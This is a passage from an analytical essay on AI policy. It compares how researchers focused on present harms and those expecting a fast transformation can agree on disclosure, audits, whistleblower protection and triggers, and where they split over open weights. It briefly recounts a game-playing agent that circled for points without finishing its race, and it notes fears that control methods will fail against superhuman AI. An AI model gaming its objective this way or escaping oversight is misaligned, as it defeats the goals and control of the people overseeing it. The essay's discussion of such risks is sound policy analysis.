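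His examples include laws that protect endangered species. One supporter may believe that people have duties to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law without persuading each other of their reasons.

Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the data to say how much crime a slightly longer sentence prevents. So the commission based its guidelines mainly on the sentences judges had typically given. As Sunstein admits, those sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, so agreement on a rule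 doesn't make it a good one.

He distinguishes agreement on particular outcomes from agreement on broad principles. Legislators who tell an agency to keep a risk "reasonable" leave their dispute for the agency to settle. Similarly, nearly everyone can agree that companies should develop AI responsibly and still disagree about whether a company may release a certain model.

### Present harms and advanced AI

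*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes such agreements between researchers who work on problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and researchers who worry about much more capable systems. This division is related to the one between the normal-technology and fast-transformation camps. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophes caused by AI itself. But the two divisions aren't quite the same, since someone can work on discrimination and still expect superintelligence soon.

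Stix and Maas trace the division partly to different standards of evidence. For example, researchers trained a program to win a boat-racing game, but it learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. One researcher may see a small preview of how a powerful AI could pursue the wrong goal, while another sees a bug in a game. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this example and think that agents built this way would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

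Differing values also divide people, though Stix and Maas say little about them. A researcher who cares as much about people not yet born as about people alive today has more reason to worry about a small chance of extinction.

Stix and Maas think the most important source of division is disagreement about what policy can achieve now. Someone who expects superintelligence may think today's problems will soon look minor, or that laws written for today's systems won't fit later ones. Stix and Maas reply that present problems affect how vulnerable society will be later, and that few people firmly believe it is too early to act. They suggest several policies that people focused on either the present or the distant future could support, including limits on tools that let governments monitor and steer their citizens. A campaigner may want those limits to protect dissidents today, while a researcher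 who thinks about the distant future may want them for fear that a regime could use more advanced tools to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas also offer two precedents. In the 1970s biologists learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, and some feared that this would create new infectious diseases. In 1975 scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared safety standards. In the second case, a community of technical and social scientists formed to oppose anti-ballistic missiles after an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. They agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with both American officials and Soviet scientists, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas contrast these cases with nanotechnology, where the public quarrel between Drexler and Smalley made cooperation harder.

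The precedents show that experts have more influence when they ask for the same thing, but neither is a very close match for AI. The scientists who opposed missile defenses shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so they agreed more completely than people do in the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. The biologists at Asilomar could change what they did in their own laboratories, but most people who study AI policy have no control over what AI companies build.

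### Do the two worries compete for attention?

Cooperation would be difficult if each group's publicity hurt the other's cause. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Britain's House of Lords gave a similar warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although its committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

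Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the *New York Times*.

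Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would look significant by chance.

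| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If doomsday stories distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in Study 2, but the drop narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in the larger Study 3. Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

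*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in concluding from these results that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were just after reading a few headlines, and a person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. But a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings. If a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and devotes four to superintelligence, it has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about discrimination.

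Critics who still see dramatic accounts of AI as a distraction are mostly thinking of institutions like these. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a paper from November 2025, describes a sustained critique that such accounts conceal political motives and draw attention away from current harms. The paper on the UN's digital compact adds that talk of extinction reflects the fears of wealthy countries and leaves out harms such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya has already suffered. The three experiments did not test this objection, because they did not measure how governments or funders divide their time and money.

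People who fear extinction may also have a practical reason to talk about other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they conclude that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign based on that finding might get more laws passed, but voters can want protection from layoffs without agreeing to limits on superintelligence.

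### What the two camps jointly asked for

The *AI 2027* team, Narayanan, Kapoor and Carlini reached an incompletely theorized agreement of their own. In a joint essay in Asterisk, they support a list of policies as well as predictions. All six accept that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe.

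They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they want governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret. They oppose giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers.

Their reasons differ. The *AI 2027* team wants outsiders to be able to see an intelligence explosion coming. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt there will be one, want better information about how people use AI and what goes wrong. The table shows how far governments had gone by December 2026.

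| Request | What governments have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety measures | California, New York, Illinois and the EU require some of it | A federal law in the United States |
| Independent audits | Illinois will require them every year from 2028 | A duty to test each model during training |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California has it, and Illinois will | A federal law |
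| Government expertise | A US order sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities | Any obligation on companies to take part |
| No AI control of critical systems | A few narrower commitments | A general rule |
| Watching for secret rapid progress | Illinois will make companies plan for the risks of models they use internally | Regular reports on how much research AI does |

The Illinois law has the strictest audit requirements. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and its most demanding rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

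National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company complies with the act, including whether it follows its own published safety plan. An audit can show that a company broke its plan, but it may not show whether the plan was good enough. Lawyers also disagree about when some duties start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the whistleblower rules to January 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) dates them to January 2028.

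The federal government has done less. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that it had taken no concrete action even on points that both camps support. Less than a month later, President Trump signed the order on testing. Several bills would go further. None has become law, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that such proposals had support in both parties.

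Governments have made the least progress on keeping AI out of critical systems. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems that help run infrastructure. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a pending American bill that would make certain developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. That ability would help if something went wrong, but the bill would not stop anyone from putting an AI in charge of a power grid.

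Outsiders also know little about progress inside the companies. Anthropic chose to announce that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research and development, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. But *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much computing power they give it. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would require developers to report, within seven days, evidence that a model can speed up the creation of more powerful AI, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

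### One side's safeguard, the other's hazard

The two camps' agreement doesn't extend to measures that decide who may have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor generally support releasing open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone can download, run and modify them, because they favor resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. People who expect superintelligence soon have more reason to favor restriction, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation.

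Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding security holes and must decide whether to publish the weights. If it does, a small hospital can run the model on its own computers and fix its software. Criminals can run it too, but the hospital has better access to its own systems and can start first. If the company keeps the model to itself, the hospital depends on its prices and permission. When thousands of hospitals rely on the same few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

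Now suppose the model is also good enough at AI research to help build a much more capable successor. Once people have downloaded it, nobody can switch off every copy, and a government that wants to stop dangerous research has to watch everyone with enough computers. If only three companies have such a model, the government can inspect all three, so the concentration of power that made the hospital vulnerable also makes inspection possible.

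Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think a compromise is unlikely to work. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But if the fast-transformation view turned out to be right, no one could recall the models already released.

But they have a good practical argument against restriction. In their May essay they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Enforcing a longer delay would mean licensing models, banning open weights, and perhaps limiting where researchers can work. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. They also point out that the American government once treated encryption software as a dangerous export and began a criminal investigation of a programmer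 who released some. It later dropped most of those limits, and encryption made online banking possible.

The value of delaying a release by a few months depends on the forecast. If AI improves gradually, a short delay mainly gives hospitals time to install updates, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could be useful. If AI is about to take over AI research, those months might be the last chance to make it safe. Encryption is also a less reassuring precedent for someone who expects superintelligence, because encryption software never acted on its own.

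A pause in development divides the camps in a similar way. It would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it would also delay tools that defenders could use, and someone would need the power to enforce it worldwide. The camps may be closer on limiting AI that builds its own successors. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, called for immediate limits on such recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies* (September 2026), his response to a statement by heads of state. Narayanan would also regulate this kind of AI.

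People can also reach the same policy from opposite premises. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks. This agreement could end quickly if the West's own AI came to seem the greater danger.

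### Two ways to decide under uncertainty

Robust decision-making means choosing a policy that works acceptably in many possible futures, rather than the best one for the future that seems most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, in which suppliers check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus. The check is useful whether the customer got the idea from an AI or from a textbook, and it doesn't require anyone to predict superintelligence.

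One version of the method compares policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available one in the future that actually happens. The scores in this table are invented.

| Policy | Score if AI is normal | Score if transformation is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage open release | 10 | −50 | 70 |
| License a few companies | −10 | 20 | 20 |
| Require reports and strengthen defenses | 6 | 5 | 15 |

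Licensing scores 20 points less than open release in the normal future but 70 points more in the fast one. Reports and defenses never score highest, but they are never more than 15 points behind the best policy, so a government that wants to avoid a serious mistake would choose them. It doesn't need to know how likely each future is, so this way of choosing suits people who reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

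But it does need the scores, and people disagree about those too. Someone who thinks that reports and DNA screening would do almost nothing against superintelligence might change the 5 to −40. That raises the policy's largest regret to 60 and makes licensing the safest choice. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 20 instead, because they expect strict licensing to leave society unprepared when a powerful model leaks.

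The other method is to agree in advance on what to do if AI reaches a measured level of ability. Suppose Ann wants a rule that halts training for six months once an AI passes a test of whether it can do AI research on its own, and a halt would cost $50 billion. Ben thinks there is a 4 percent chance that an AI will pass by 2030, so he expects the rule to cost $2 billion. He may accept that in return for something he wants, such as fewer restrictions in the meantime. Their different forecasts make the deal possible, because Ben expects to give up little and Ann, who thinks an AI will probably pass, gets the protection she cares about most.

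Trump's order of 2 June 2026 uses a mild trigger of this kind. Agencies are to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The National Security Agency then decides which models cross it. The government asks companies to give it up to 30 days to assess those models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

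The order's main weakness is that it requires nothing when a model crosses the threshold. Participation is voluntary, and the text rules out compulsory licensing. Outsiders also can't check a classified test, and a model may be dangerous in ways unrelated to hacking.

A trigger for self-improvement would be even harder to write because, according to the Los Angeles Times, companies define the term differently. A trigger that counts any help from AI would have gone off years ago, while one that counts only a fully autonomous process might go off too late. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from the kind that needs stronger safeguards.

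Like cruxes, triggers work best when people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. In Karger and colleagues' survey, most of the disagreement about the long-run economy was about what developments would mean, not whether they would happen. If Ben thinks an AI that passed the research test would still be easy to control, he has little reason to accept a halt, even one that is unlikely to be triggered.

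### Is the overlap too thin?

Someone who expects a fast transformation can object that the two camps agree only on measures that would not be enough. In the joint essay, the *AI 2027* team says it expects methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. By the time an audit revealed that a company's AI was misaligned, nobody might be able to do anything about it.

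The dates strengthen the objection. Illinois will not require annual audits until January 2028, but in November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies slowed down. If they are right, the only annual audits that any American state requires will begin after the event they most want auditors to see.

Even the shared demand to keep AI out of critical systems may not last. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI and deciding how to use it will remain human work. Stix and Maas warn that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle in this way, because people who have never compared their reasons don't know when those reasons will lead them to disagree.

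The agreed measures are still better than nothing. Disclosure could give legislators the evidence they need to pass a stricter law, and Ann can support audits while continuing to campaign for a pause. But legislators may decide that the audits have solved the problem. Stix and Maas mention a similar risk, that a quick agreement on one policy may end a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer a different one. Ben expects decades of gradual change, so he can wait to resume that discussion.
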